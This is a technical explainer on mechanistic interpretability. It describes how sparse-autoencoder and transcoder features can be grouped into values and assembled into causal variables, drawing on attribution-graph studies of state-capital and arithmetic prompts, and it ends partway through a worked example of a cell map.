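# Assembling sparse dictionary features into multi-valued causal variables

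## Dictionary features and the variables of a causal model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can interpret, called features. One feature may be active on text about Texas and another on text about California. An SAE's full set of features, its dictionary, can number in the thousands or millions. A causal model describes a computation using variables. Each variable takes exactly one value at a time, and an experimenter can set it to a different value and derive what follows. For example, the hypothesis that a language model first determines which state a city is in, and only then that state's capital, involves a variable, "the state", whose values include Texas and California. A dictionary has features for Texas and features for California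 but no single variable for the state, so someone has to assemble the variable from those features.

### Features and attribution graphs

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). This list is the activation vector. Its individual entries are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often fires in several unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, name superposition as a possible cause: a network may represent more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. An SAE is a way of searching for those directions. It rebuilds an activation vector x as

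x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed bias vector, dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the activation of that feature on the input at hand. To compute the activations, the SAE multiplies x by an encoder matrix, adds a second bias and turns every negative result into zero. Most activations come out as zero on any one input, so the sum has few terms although n is large. According to Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers at that AI company decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features. (The SAE of Cunningham and colleagues leaves out b and reuses the encoder matrix, transposed, as the decoder. The principle is the same.)

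Training minimises a sum of two terms, in their version

‖x − x̂‖² + α(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the total activation weighted by α. A larger α makes the description sparser but the reconstruction less accurate, and Cunningham and colleagues found this loss of accuracy in the dictionaries they trained. They also hold every direction at the same length. Otherwise training could shrink the second term by lengthening the directions and lowering the activations to match, without changing the reconstruction. Neither term depends on how the language model later uses the activations, or on whether two features represent alternative values of the same variable.

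A transcoder has a different target. It takes the input of a layer and predicts that layer's output, so its features stand in for a step of the computation, where those of an SAE describe a state. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder for the MLP layers of a transformer, the layers that process each token position separately. A feature there reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so that the predicted output of layer ℓ is

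ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the activations of the features in layer k and W(k→ℓ) their decoder directions for layer ℓ. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. When they put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. That is far from a perfect copy, and for the study of a single prompt they add the missing remainder back in as error terms.

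Such a study produces an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate outputs. An edge from node s to node t has the weight a(s) × w(s→t), the activation of s times the strength of the linear connection. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation threshold. The edges are linear because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns (the weights by which a transformer moves information between tokens) at their values on the prompt. The graph therefore does not explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers then group nodes with similar meanings and roles into supernodes, mostly by hand.

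In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features promote Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote features for saying "Austin". The graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, as expected from the graph. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

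### A causal model of the Dallas prompt

The same computation can be described by a causal model with three variables: City, State and Capital. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The prompt sets City, which can be Dallas, Oakland and so on. The mechanism of State returns the state that City is in, and the mechanism of Capital returns the capital of State. When City is Dallas, State is Texas and Capital is Austin.

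A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Setting State to California while the prompt still mentions Dallas removes City's influence on State. The unchanged mechanism for Capital then returns Sacramento, while City remains Dallas because State has no causal effect on it. The causal model therefore predicts an outcome that no ordinary prompt would reveal. A network that had memorised "Dallas, so Austin" would also answer the original question correctly, but it would have no intermediate representation of the state to change.

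The chain is a simplification even for this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so a fuller model would include a direct arrow from City to Capital. If the shortcut is strong, some push towards Austin will remain even when the experimenter cleanly sets State to California. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the experimenter chose the wrong features for State, or that the three-variable chain is wrong.

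### Cells, cell maps and interchange interventions

For the causal model to describe the network and not just its answers, its variables must correspond to parts of the network. The theory of causal abstraction defines this correspondence. Here, the low-level variables are feature activations, one for each feature at each token position, and the high-level variables are City, State and Capital. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, connect the two levels by an alignment with two parts. The first is a partition of the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells, one for each high-level variable, plus a cell for the leftovers. The second is a cell map for each high-level variable, which takes the joint activations in that variable's cell and returns one of the variable's values. The cell for State might contain all features for US states, and its cell map would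 return Texas when the Texas features are the active ones.

The high-level model is then an abstraction of the low-level one if two procedures give the same values for City, State and Capital for every intervention that has a translation. In the first, the experimenter intervenes on the features, runs the network, and translates the result with the cell maps. In the second, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then computes its effects in the three-variable model.

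Beckers and Halpern (2018), who defined this constructive form of abstraction, warn in *Abstracting Causal Models* against careless clustering of variables. Merging variables X, Y and Z into their sum is legitimate only if settings with equal sums have equal consequences. Their election example shows another difficulty. A low-level model has 99 voters and two campaign advertisements, and the high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups. This works for interventions on the advertisements, but if the experimenter may also change voter 3's vote alone, it is unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to that change. Features raise the same problem. If five features stand for Texas, doubling one of them is a valid operation on the network, but it has no obvious counterpart in a model where State is either Texas or something else.

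*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) avoids this by admitting only interventions that set a complete cell. A cell map still usually maps many settings to one value, so any setting that maps to California could be used to set State to California. In an exact abstraction, the choice doesn't affect the high-level outcome. Abstractions of real networks are only approximate, so an experimenter needs a setting rule to choose which activations to write, and a poor choice can produce the wrong outcome even when the variable is otherwise sound.

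An interchange intervention uses activations from a real input. The experimenter runs the network on a source prompt about Oakland, records the activations in the cell of State, and writes them into a run on the base prompt about Dallas. The causal model predicts Sacramento. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such trials in which the network and the causal model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a toy network that takes two pairs of shapes and judges whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal. It has only 81 possible inputs, so they could run every combination of base and source and confirm the abstraction. With a language model, one has to sample prompt pairs, and the score depends on which pairs are chosen. For example, pairing a Dallas base with a Houston source doesn't test State, because the correct answer is Austin with or without the intervention.

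The same procedure yields a cell map, so nobody has to specify one by hand. The cell's pattern on the Oakland prompt maps to California because the causal model assigns California to that prompt. The map is undefined for patterns that no input produces. If two inputs produce the same pattern but the causal model assigns them different states, the map is inconsistent and the proposed abstraction fails.

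With an SAE, the intervention changes the activation vector x to

x′ = x + Σ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ)dᵢ

where a′ᵢ is the activation of feature i on the source prompt and the sum runs over the features in the cell. Cunningham and colleagues used this formula on sentences in which a model has to supply a name, such as the person who receives a snack, with source sentences that differed in the name. Editing a fairly small number of features brought the output closer to that of the source than editing the same number of principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). This is good evidence that features are handy units for intervention. It does not show that the edited features form a variable, because an algorithm had ranked them by their effect on the output, whatever they stood for. The formula also leaves the reconstruction error of the base prompt where it was. An SAE that rebuilt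 activations perfectly would amount to a change of coordinates, as Geiger and colleagues note, but in practice the error is never zero. If part of the information about Texas sits in that error, no edit to the features will remove it.

### From features to variables

If a dictionary had exactly one feature for each of the fifty US states, the fifty activations would still not be equivalent to the variable State. An activation can be any non-negative number, while a state is either Texas or it isn't. The encoder uses separate weights for each activation, and a high value for Texas does not limit the value for California. Even if each feature is treated as simply on or off, fifty features allow 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a quadrillion, while State has fifty values. A sentence that compares Texas with California may well activate both features, and a recipe may well activate neither. The sparsity penalty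 penalizes each additional active feature, but it penalizes Texas with California no more than Texas with cattle, and nothing else in the dictionary marks the two states as mutually exclusive.

Actual dictionaries are further from the ideal because several features can stand for one value. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on "Digital", each tuned to different spellings and contexts of the word, although only its first letter mattered for the acronym. Cunningham and colleagues also show three features for apostrophes in different contexts. A larger dictionary tends to split a feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features per value depends partly on the training budget.

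Other values may have no feature. When Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. They leave open whether the model had no plan in the other half or the transcoder had no feature for the word. A feature can also exist but fail to fire in some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. And some features represent more than one concept. Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in a Michael Jordan supernode even though it fires more strongly on the word "synergy". This matters little for one prompt, but cells must not overlap, so a feature that represents two concepts can go into only one cell.

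Geiger and colleagues treat aligning features with variables as a separate task that begins after the dictionary is finished. The task involves two kinds of grouping, which require different evidence. The first collects the features that stand for a single value, such as all those that represent Texas, into a value group. The second joins the value groups for Texas, California and the other states into the cell of the variable State, with a cell map that returns one of them at a time.

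The features within a value group have similar downstream effects and are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues want the nodes of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Value groups that belong to the same variable, by contrast, do the same job on different prompts, and only one of them should be active on prompts like the Dallas one. So a clustering method that looks for features that fire together can find the Texas group, but it will keep that group separate from the California group. A single attribution graph doesn't help either, because it contains only features that were active on its prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace a second prompt, about Oakland, to find the California features they swapped in for the Texas ones.

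A researcher can select a cell without forming value groups first. Geiger and colleagues mention a learned mask, which switches features in or out of the cell until interventions on it have the effect that the causal model predicts. The mask locates the variable but doesn't list which features mean Texas, and a researcher needs that list to set the state without a source prompt.

The two groupings also go wrong in different ways. If a Texas feature is missing from its value group, an experimenter who sets the state to California leaves that feature unchanged, and the network may still answer Austin. If a group that belongs to another variable, such as the language of the prompt, is placed in the cell of State, the experimenter changes the state and the language at once, and the network may give the right capital in the wrong language.

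## Grouping the features that stand for one value

To change the state from Texas to California, an experimenter must first find the features through which the network represents Texas. No dictionary lists them, so the experimenter must decide which features count as the same. Two features may fire on similar text, fire at the same time, write similar directions into the activations, or play the same role in a computation, and features that match in one of these ways may differ in another. Researchers usually group features on the attribution graph of one prompt, where the groups are called supernodes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. By the middle of 2026, three teams had published ways to automate this work.

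### Four features under four criteria

An invented example shows how far the criteria can diverge. Suppose that a model reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and that its dictionary contains these four features:

- Texas fires on the state's name and on its cities, and it promotes later features for saying "Austin".
- Anti-Austin fires on the same text as Texas but lowers the score of "Austin".
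- California fires on that state's name and cities.
- Say Austin fires just before the word "Austin" and raises its score.

Grouping features by meaning, where a feature's meaning is taken to be the text on which it fires, will put Texas and Anti-Austin together. Grouping by co-activation in ordinary text would add Say Austin, because passages about Texas often mention its capital.

Decoder similarity gives a different answer. Suppose decoder directions have three coordinates, which stand for "a US state", "Texas as opposed to California" and "the word Austin". If the Texas feature has direction (3, 1, 0) and the California feature has (3, −1, 0), their cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8. If the Anti-Austin feature has (0, 1, −3), its cosine similarity with Texas is only 0.1. Clustering by direction would therefore group Texas with California, because both mostly write "a US state", even though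 these are the two features the experimenter most needs to keep apart.

The three active features have different causal roles on the Dallas prompt. Texas promotes the answer through other features, Say Austin promotes it directly, and Anti-Austin opposes it. California is inactive on this prompt and has no causal role.

| Criterion | Groups |
|---|---|
| Meaning | Texas + Anti-Austin; California; Say Austin |
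| Co-activation | Texas + Anti-Austin + Say Austin; California |
| Decoder similarity | Texas + California; Anti-Austin; Say Austin |
| Causal role on this prompt | Texas; Anti-Austin; Say Austin (California has no role) |

The best grouping depends on its use. The Anti-Austin feature is a good indicator that the state is Texas, so including it in the Texas group helps with reading the variable. Including it is a problem when the experimenter wants to strengthen Texas, because doubling the Texas and Anti-Austin features together increases both the push towards "Austin" and the push against it.

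### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group features that fire in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges in the graph, depending on the claim they want to make about a mechanism. They also tried clustering features automatically, using decoder vectors and the graph's adjacency matrix, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

A supernode groups nodes, and each node is a feature at one token position. If a feature fires at two positions in the prompt, it contributes two nodes, which can go into different supernodes. This matters for causal variables because, when a prompt mentions two states, the model may represent both with the same features and distinguish them only by position.

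A group can contain quite different kinds of features. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" supernode contains features sensitive to the name "Michael", a first-layer feature that recognises the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that fire on both Jordan and something unrelated. All of them contribute information about Jordan on this prompt.

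To test the groups, Ameisen and colleagues inhibit one supernode by multiplying each of its activations by −1. They apply this change over a range of layers without recomputing the layers inside the range, which prevents knock-on effects there. They also hold the attention patterns at their values from the undisturbed run. Then they record the total activation of every other supernode as a fraction of its original value, and the effect on the output.

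In their acronym example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Inhibiting the features for one of the words weakened the features for saying its initial. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA". On the Jordan prompt, inhibiting either "Michael Jordan" or "sport" strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other group, so the two groups appear to lie on parallel paths. Similarly, the Dallas experiment of Lindsey and colleagues weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features for saying a capital.

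Such selective effects are good evidence that the boundaries between groups follow the steps of the computation. A group that mixed Dallas features with features for saying a capital would not have produced that contrast. The evidence about membership within a group is weaker. If one of five features in "Texas" produces the whole effect, inhibiting all five together gives the same result as if they contributed equally. If a sixth Texas feature is missing from the group, inhibiting the other five still produces a drop, but a smaller one. Ameisen and colleagues also pick, for each supernode, the range of layers that suppresses the output most. This is a reasonable way to find where a group acts, but it makes the size of the effect a best case.

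### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features based on a short description of each. The features come from transcoders for single layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. GPT-5 mini also writes the descriptions, using five text excerpts on which a feature fires and a list of the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. For the Dallas prompt, GPT-5 mini describes one feature as Texas, including Texan cities and counties, and another as "capital" in the financial sense. It describes a third, which fires on small words such as "in" and "from" before place names, as "say capital city".

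GPT-5 mini groups the features in three phases. It first receives the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the three most likely next tokens, and proposes named groups. It then receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, to a new group if the concept is missing, or to no group. Finally, it reviews the whole result, removing groups that don't matter for the prompt, merging equivalent ones and moving misplaced features.

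The instructions include much of what human annotators do tacitly. Features that represent a concept must stay separate from features that promote saying it, and features that suppress it form their own group. Purely grammatical features normally stay ungrouped. In the invented example, these rules would separate Anti-Austin from Texas if the description of Anti-Austin mentions the suppression. The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585.

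Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for the open-source library circuit-tracer. They used two tests, each of which gives a language model a written description of a supernode. In feature detection, the model has to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it has to pick which five of ten excerpts activate a feature of the supernode.

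| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The pipeline has a clear lead only in feature detection, where it has two advantages. First, the test measures whether a feature's description fits its group, and the pipeline formed its groups from those descriptions. A person who grouped two features because of their edges may have had a good reason that doesn't appear in either description. Second, Patel and colleagues draw the distractors from the ungrouped features of the same graph, so if a pipeline has already grouped almost everything relevant, the distractors are mostly irrelevant and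 easy to reject. In text detection, the automatic and human groups perform about equally well. The results therefore support the claim that the automatic groups are as interpretable as the human ones, but they don't show whether either kind is correct.

A second experiment more closely resembles searching for the features that stand for one value. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. Of the other three pruned graphs, two contained suitable features that the pipeline did not group, and one contained none.

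This rate is impressive, but the criterion for a match is fairly lenient because it requires only a supernode with the right name. A group called "Texas" counts whether it contains all the Texas features in the graph or only half of them, and half may not be enough to set the state. The experiment also used severe pruning, which may have removed some Texas features from the graph before the grouping began.

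Patel and colleagues then tested the recovered groups by changing their activations in the network. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether the model had originally answered the prompt correctly or not. The groups therefore carry information about the state that the network uses. These tests can't establish whether the groups carry all of that information, because a partial group would move the probability in the same directions.

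### Grouping by attribution profile

A description written from text excerpts covers the token on which a feature fires and the words around it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that such descriptions are too local, because a feature may depend on much earlier words and affect much later outputs. They tested the first claim on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, by sampling 128 neurons from each layer. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

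The ADAG method groups features without using their descriptions. It compares them by two lists of numbers, which together form an attribution profile. The method would also accept dictionary features, but all the main experiments so far use individual neurons from the MLP layers.

Take a neuron with activation m on a prompt of n tokens. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i, and let y₁ to yₖ be the scores (logits) that the model gives to k candidate next tokens before it converts the scores into probabilities. The input attribution of the neuron is

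Attr = (x₁·∂m/∂x₁, …, xₙ·∂m/∂xₙ)

and its output contribution is

Contrib = (m·∂y₁/∂m, …, m·∂yₖ/∂m)

The first list records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt. The second records how much the neuron raises or lowers each candidate's score. Arora and colleagues compute the derivatives on a linearised version of the network, in which the nonlinear parts act as fixed multipliers, much as Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns. On the Dallas prompt, a Texas neuron would typically have a large entry for "Dallas" in the first list and a positive entry for "Austin" in the second.

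For two neurons on the same prompt, let p be the cosine similarity of their input attributions and q that of their output contributions, with negative values replaced by zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

s = 2pq / (p + q)

which is high only if both p and q are high. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same word but push the output in opposite directions, q becomes zero and so does s. Texas and Anti-Austin from the example would be such a pair, and Arora and colleagues report that neurons of this kind are common. They average s over the prompts on which both neurons survive the pruning of the graph. If there is no such prompt, they set the similarity to zero.

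That last rule helps to keep different values apart, because the neurons for Texas and for California rarely matter on the same prompt. But it can also separate neurons that stand for the same value. If one Texas neuron matters only on prompts about Dallas and another only on prompts about Houston, their direct similarity is zero, and they can end up in one group only through other neurons that resemble both.

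The groups come from spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as points in a network, with the similarities in a matrix S as the strengths of their links. If D is the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others, the method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the eigenvectors that belong to the k smallest eigenvalues (k is now the number of clusters). These eigenvectors give every neuron k coordinates, and the standard k-means algorithm divides the neurons into k clusters by distance. Dividing by D keeps neurons with many strong links from dominating. Arora and colleagues pick k by hand. For their set of prompts about capitals they used 64.

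They compared variants of the procedure using three measures. The first is the coefficient of variation of cluster sizes, which is high if one giant cluster absorbs most of the neurons. The second is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as neurons become more similar to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The third is the percentage of pairs within a cluster whose effects on the candidate outputs all have opposite signs. With 64 clusters the main results were:

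| Clustering method | Variation in size (lower is better) | Silhouette (higher is better) | Opposed pairs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, harmonic mean, normalised by D | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Spectral, ordinary mean (negatives set to zero), normalised by D | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Spectral, harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Spectral, ordinary mean (negatives set to zero), not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
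| k-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward's hierarchical clustering on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

Normalisation appears to matter more than the harmonic mean. Without normalisation, the clusters become very unequal and mix opposing neurons, whichever mean is used. The harmonic mean modestly improves on the ordinary mean when normalisation is applied. The silhouette of 0.19 is low, though higher than the 0.07 obtained with 16 clusters, which suggests that many neurons lie between groups and would change groups under a different k. None of the three measures depends on whether a cluster corresponds to a value such as Texas.

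On the Dallas prompt, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues removed one cluster at a time by setting its neurons to zero, and found that most removals had little effect. Removing the cluster that their pipeline had labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. This is the expected result if the model goes from city to state to capital and the last step fails, leaving the state as the output. Removing the cluster "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing a third cluster, which opposes the capitals of southern states, raised "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected for an inhibitor.

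The "Dallas Texas" cluster shows how hard it can be to isolate a single value. Its label names a city and a state, which are values of two different variables in the causal model. When people grouped this circuit's neurons by hand, they made separate supernodes for Dallas and Texas. If the automatic cluster does contain neurons for both, then setting it to zero disturbs City and State at once, and the result cannot confirm that the network computes one from the other. "Austin" also remained the most likely answer after the intervention. This could be because the cluster lacks some Texas neurons, or because the network uses a shortcut like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

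Arora and colleagues used those hand-made supernodes to compare labels written by people and by language models. They asked a simulator, another language model, to predict a group's profile from its label alone, and measured the correlation with the true profile. For input attributions, an expert and the automatic labeller scored about the same, 0.78 and 0.77 on average. For output contributions, the expert scored 0.65 and the labeller 0.81. The gap was widest for the group "Dallas", where the expert scored 0.61 and the labeller 0.95. People seem fairly good at recognising what a group responds to but worse at stating its effect on the output, which is what matters for intervening.

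### Grouping by responses to probe prompts

A single prompt often leaves a feature's function ambiguous. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give the example of a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt. The feature could detect "is" or prepare the next word. To find out which, they run the model on a handful of related sentences, called probes. A language model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes probes about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The feature fired on several small words, most strongly on a "the" directly before "capital", so it is a feature for saying "capital".

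For every feature in the graph, Birardi and Paulo condense such responses into an activation signature. The signature contains, among other numbers, the share of probes in which the feature peaks on its most usual token, the number of different tokens on which it peaks, the share of peaks that fall on function words such as "is" and "the", and a measure of how concentrated its activity is. A fixed series of rules then assigns one of four roles, and the first rule that applies decides:

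- A dictionary feature peaks on one and the same token in at least 80% of the probes.
- A Say-X feature peaks on function words and lies in layer 7 or above.
- A relationship feature is active across much of a sentence without a clear peak.
- A concept feature peaks on several related content words, such as the name of a painter and the title of a painting.

The program names each dictionary or concept feature after the content word on which it fires most strongly. It names a Say-X feature after the content word that the feature seems to predict, which it looks for within seven tokens. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The evidence that features belong together is therefore their pattern of activation on chosen sentences, which the rules translate into a role and a name.

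A reader can trace each assignment to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible with a language model's judgement. The rules also look fairly stable. When Birardi and Paulo moved each of the four main thresholds by 10%, between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features changed role. The number of roles is more of a convention, since unsupervised clustering of the signatures of about 8,000 features favoured between 8 and 13 clusters, depending on the method.

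The naming rule is the weaker part because it can split one value into two groups. One feature in a graph about Rhode Island behaves like a detector for that state, but the program names it "Island" because it peaks on that token. A second feature for the same state that peaked on "Rhode" would go into a different supernode. The rules also depend on a list of English function words, and in an early trial on a French prompt, the grouping became incoherent until the authors added French ones.

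For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained 1,182 features of a public cross-layer transcoder. The program placed 458 of them in eight supernodes: capital, state, Texas, Dallas, Austin, Say (capital), Say (Texas) and Say (Austin). Birardi and Paulo used two scores to compare this result with a public graph in which a person had put 21 features into five supernodes. Completeness is the share of incoming edges in the selected subgraph, weighted by influence on the output, that come from grouped features. Replacement is the share of the input tokens' total influence on the output that passes through grouped features.

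| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from probes | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Both scores measure how much of the computation the grouped features cover, regardless of how the features are divided among the groups. Moving half of the Dallas features to Texas, or putting all 458 into one supernode, would leave both scores unchanged. Larger selections also tend to score higher. The automatic grouping uses about 22 times as many features as the human one, so its higher replacement score is not surprising. It is perhaps more striking that 21 well-chosen features reach a completeness of 0.70. Testing whether the right features are in the right groups requires intervening on each group separately, as Birardi and Paulo also do by swapping one state for another.

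They do not compare the probe method with other clustering methods in their paper, arguing that the literature has no standard one. A blog post on the same pipeline, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, claims better results than geometric clustering on interpretability metrics, but this claim deserves little weight because the paper includes no such comparison.

### Why the groups belong to a prompt

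The results of all these methods apply to a particular prompt or set of prompts, and can change with the prompt. Patel and colleagues account for this by instructing GPT-5 mini to keep a distinction only if it helps explain what the model did with the prompt. In their Dallas example, the features for surrounding southern states might merge into one supernode, while Texas keeps its own.

Grouping the Oklahoma and Louisiana features as "neighbouring states" makes sense for reading the Dallas graph, where both states play the same minor part as possible wrong answers. It is a problem for assembling the variable State, because Oklahoma is a separate value of that variable, and a prompt about Tulsa would require its features to be separate from those for Louisiana. A researcher therefore cannot use the group to set the state to Oklahoma, and has to trace a prompt about Oklahoma, form the groups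 again, and check that the two sets of groups are compatible.

Annotators group features at different granularities even on the same prompt. For a French sentence about the season after spring, the human annotators made a general group for seasons and times of year, while Patel and colleagues' pipeline found a group for saying "summer". On an analogy between countries and languages, the pipeline separated countries, nationality adjectives and names of languages, while the human groups were broader. A general group for seasons is a reasonable summary of the graph, but it cannot serve as the value "summer" of a variable Season because it mixes summer with the other seasons.

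The other two methods also depend on the prompts used. Birardi and Paulo take their signatures from probes that a language model wrote around one prompt. They acknowledge that a feature may have several meanings in the dictionary as a whole and needs to be unambiguous only within the family of prompts they study. Arora and colleagues average their similarities over a set of prompts, so one partition covers all the capitals. A shared partition is closer to what a causal variable requires, but it assigns each neuron to a single cluster even if the neuron does different jobs on different prompts.

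A supernode can also be smaller than a value group. The probe method separates Texas from Say (Texas), and Patel and colleagues' instructions require a similar separation. Separating them is useful in a diagram because the two groups act at different stages. But both carry the information that the state is Texas, so the value group for Texas would be the union of several supernodes that correspond to stages of processing within it.

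The choice between neurons and dictionary features also affects which values appear. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on both for the 100 prompts about capitals. It grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons, so they kept more neurons per graph to obtain groups of comparable size. On a prompt about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a supernode for Vermont. On a prompt about Wilmington, the neuron graph lacked the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that appeared in the transcoder graph. The neurons may still contain information about Vermont, because a grouping that relies on short descriptions will miss a value if each neuron carries a little of it and no neuron's description mentions it.

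### Arithmetic

States and capitals are easy cases because ordinary text names them, but addition is harder. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found by hand that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths at once. One computes the final digit, and others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. Inhibiting the features for the final digit of 36 weakened the whole final-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final digit of 59 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The final digit of the sum is a good candidate for a causal variable, with ten mutually exclusive values.

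Patel and colleagues applied their pipeline to about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers and did not recover this structure. The pipeline produced 1,885 supernodes. A language model sorted them by name, placing 65% under surface tokens, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% under saying a number. Only 12 supernodes, about 1%, had names referring to a mechanism of arithmetic. The setting may partly explain this result, since Patel and colleagues used a smaller model and a different type of transcoder than Ameisen and colleagues did, and the corresponding features may be less distinct there.

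The problem did not show up in the quality scores. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, the groups reached 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection, well above the 10% and 50% expected by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, a group of features that all fire on the digit 4 is coherent but may still not match the variable that the network computes with.

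The two attempts also used different evidence. To label the addition features, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all two-digit additions and plotted when each feature fired, rather than relying on ordinary text alone. A feature for sums ending in 5 appeared as a regular pattern. The pipeline had five excerpts per feature, taken from general text. In such excerpts the same feature might fire on a year, a price and a page number, so "numbers" would be a fair description.

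## Joining the values into one variable that can be read and set

An experimenter who has a group of features for each US state, such as Texas or California, still needs a cell map to read the current state and a setting rule to change it. Published swaps of one state for another depend on both, but the papers mostly spell out only the setting rule.

The groups also have to be compatible, because they usually come from different attribution graphs. Birardi and Paulo compared the groups that their program formed for the Dallas prompt and the matching Oakland prompt. The two graphs shared 148 features, and 119 of these belonged to the same group in both, usually because they respond to small words or to the task itself. But four features belonged to the Texas group on one prompt and the California group on the other, and 15 moved from Say (Austin) to Say (Sacramento). A feature that is active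 for both states may represent that some state is under discussion, but not which one. If it stays in both value groups, a swap from Texas to California will both suppress and amplify it.

### A worked example

Suppose a dictionary has three features for Texas, two for California and two for Oklahoma. Their typical activations, averaged over prompts about a city in the matching state, are 6, 4 and 2 for Texas, 5 and 5 for California, and 3 and 1 for Oklahoma. The typical totals are therefore 12, 10 and 4.

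The simplest cell map adds up the activations in each group. It returns the state with the largest total if that total exceeds a threshold, here 3, and "none" otherwise. This works for Dallas but fails for Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma. On the Tulsa prompt, the Oklahoma features reach their typical total of 4, but the Texas features reach 5 because the two states often appear together in text. The Texas group has the larger total only because it has more features and they fire more strongly.

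Dividing each total by its typical value corrects this. If T(v) is the total for state v on the current prompt and M(v) is its typical total, the share is

r(v) = T(v) / M(v)

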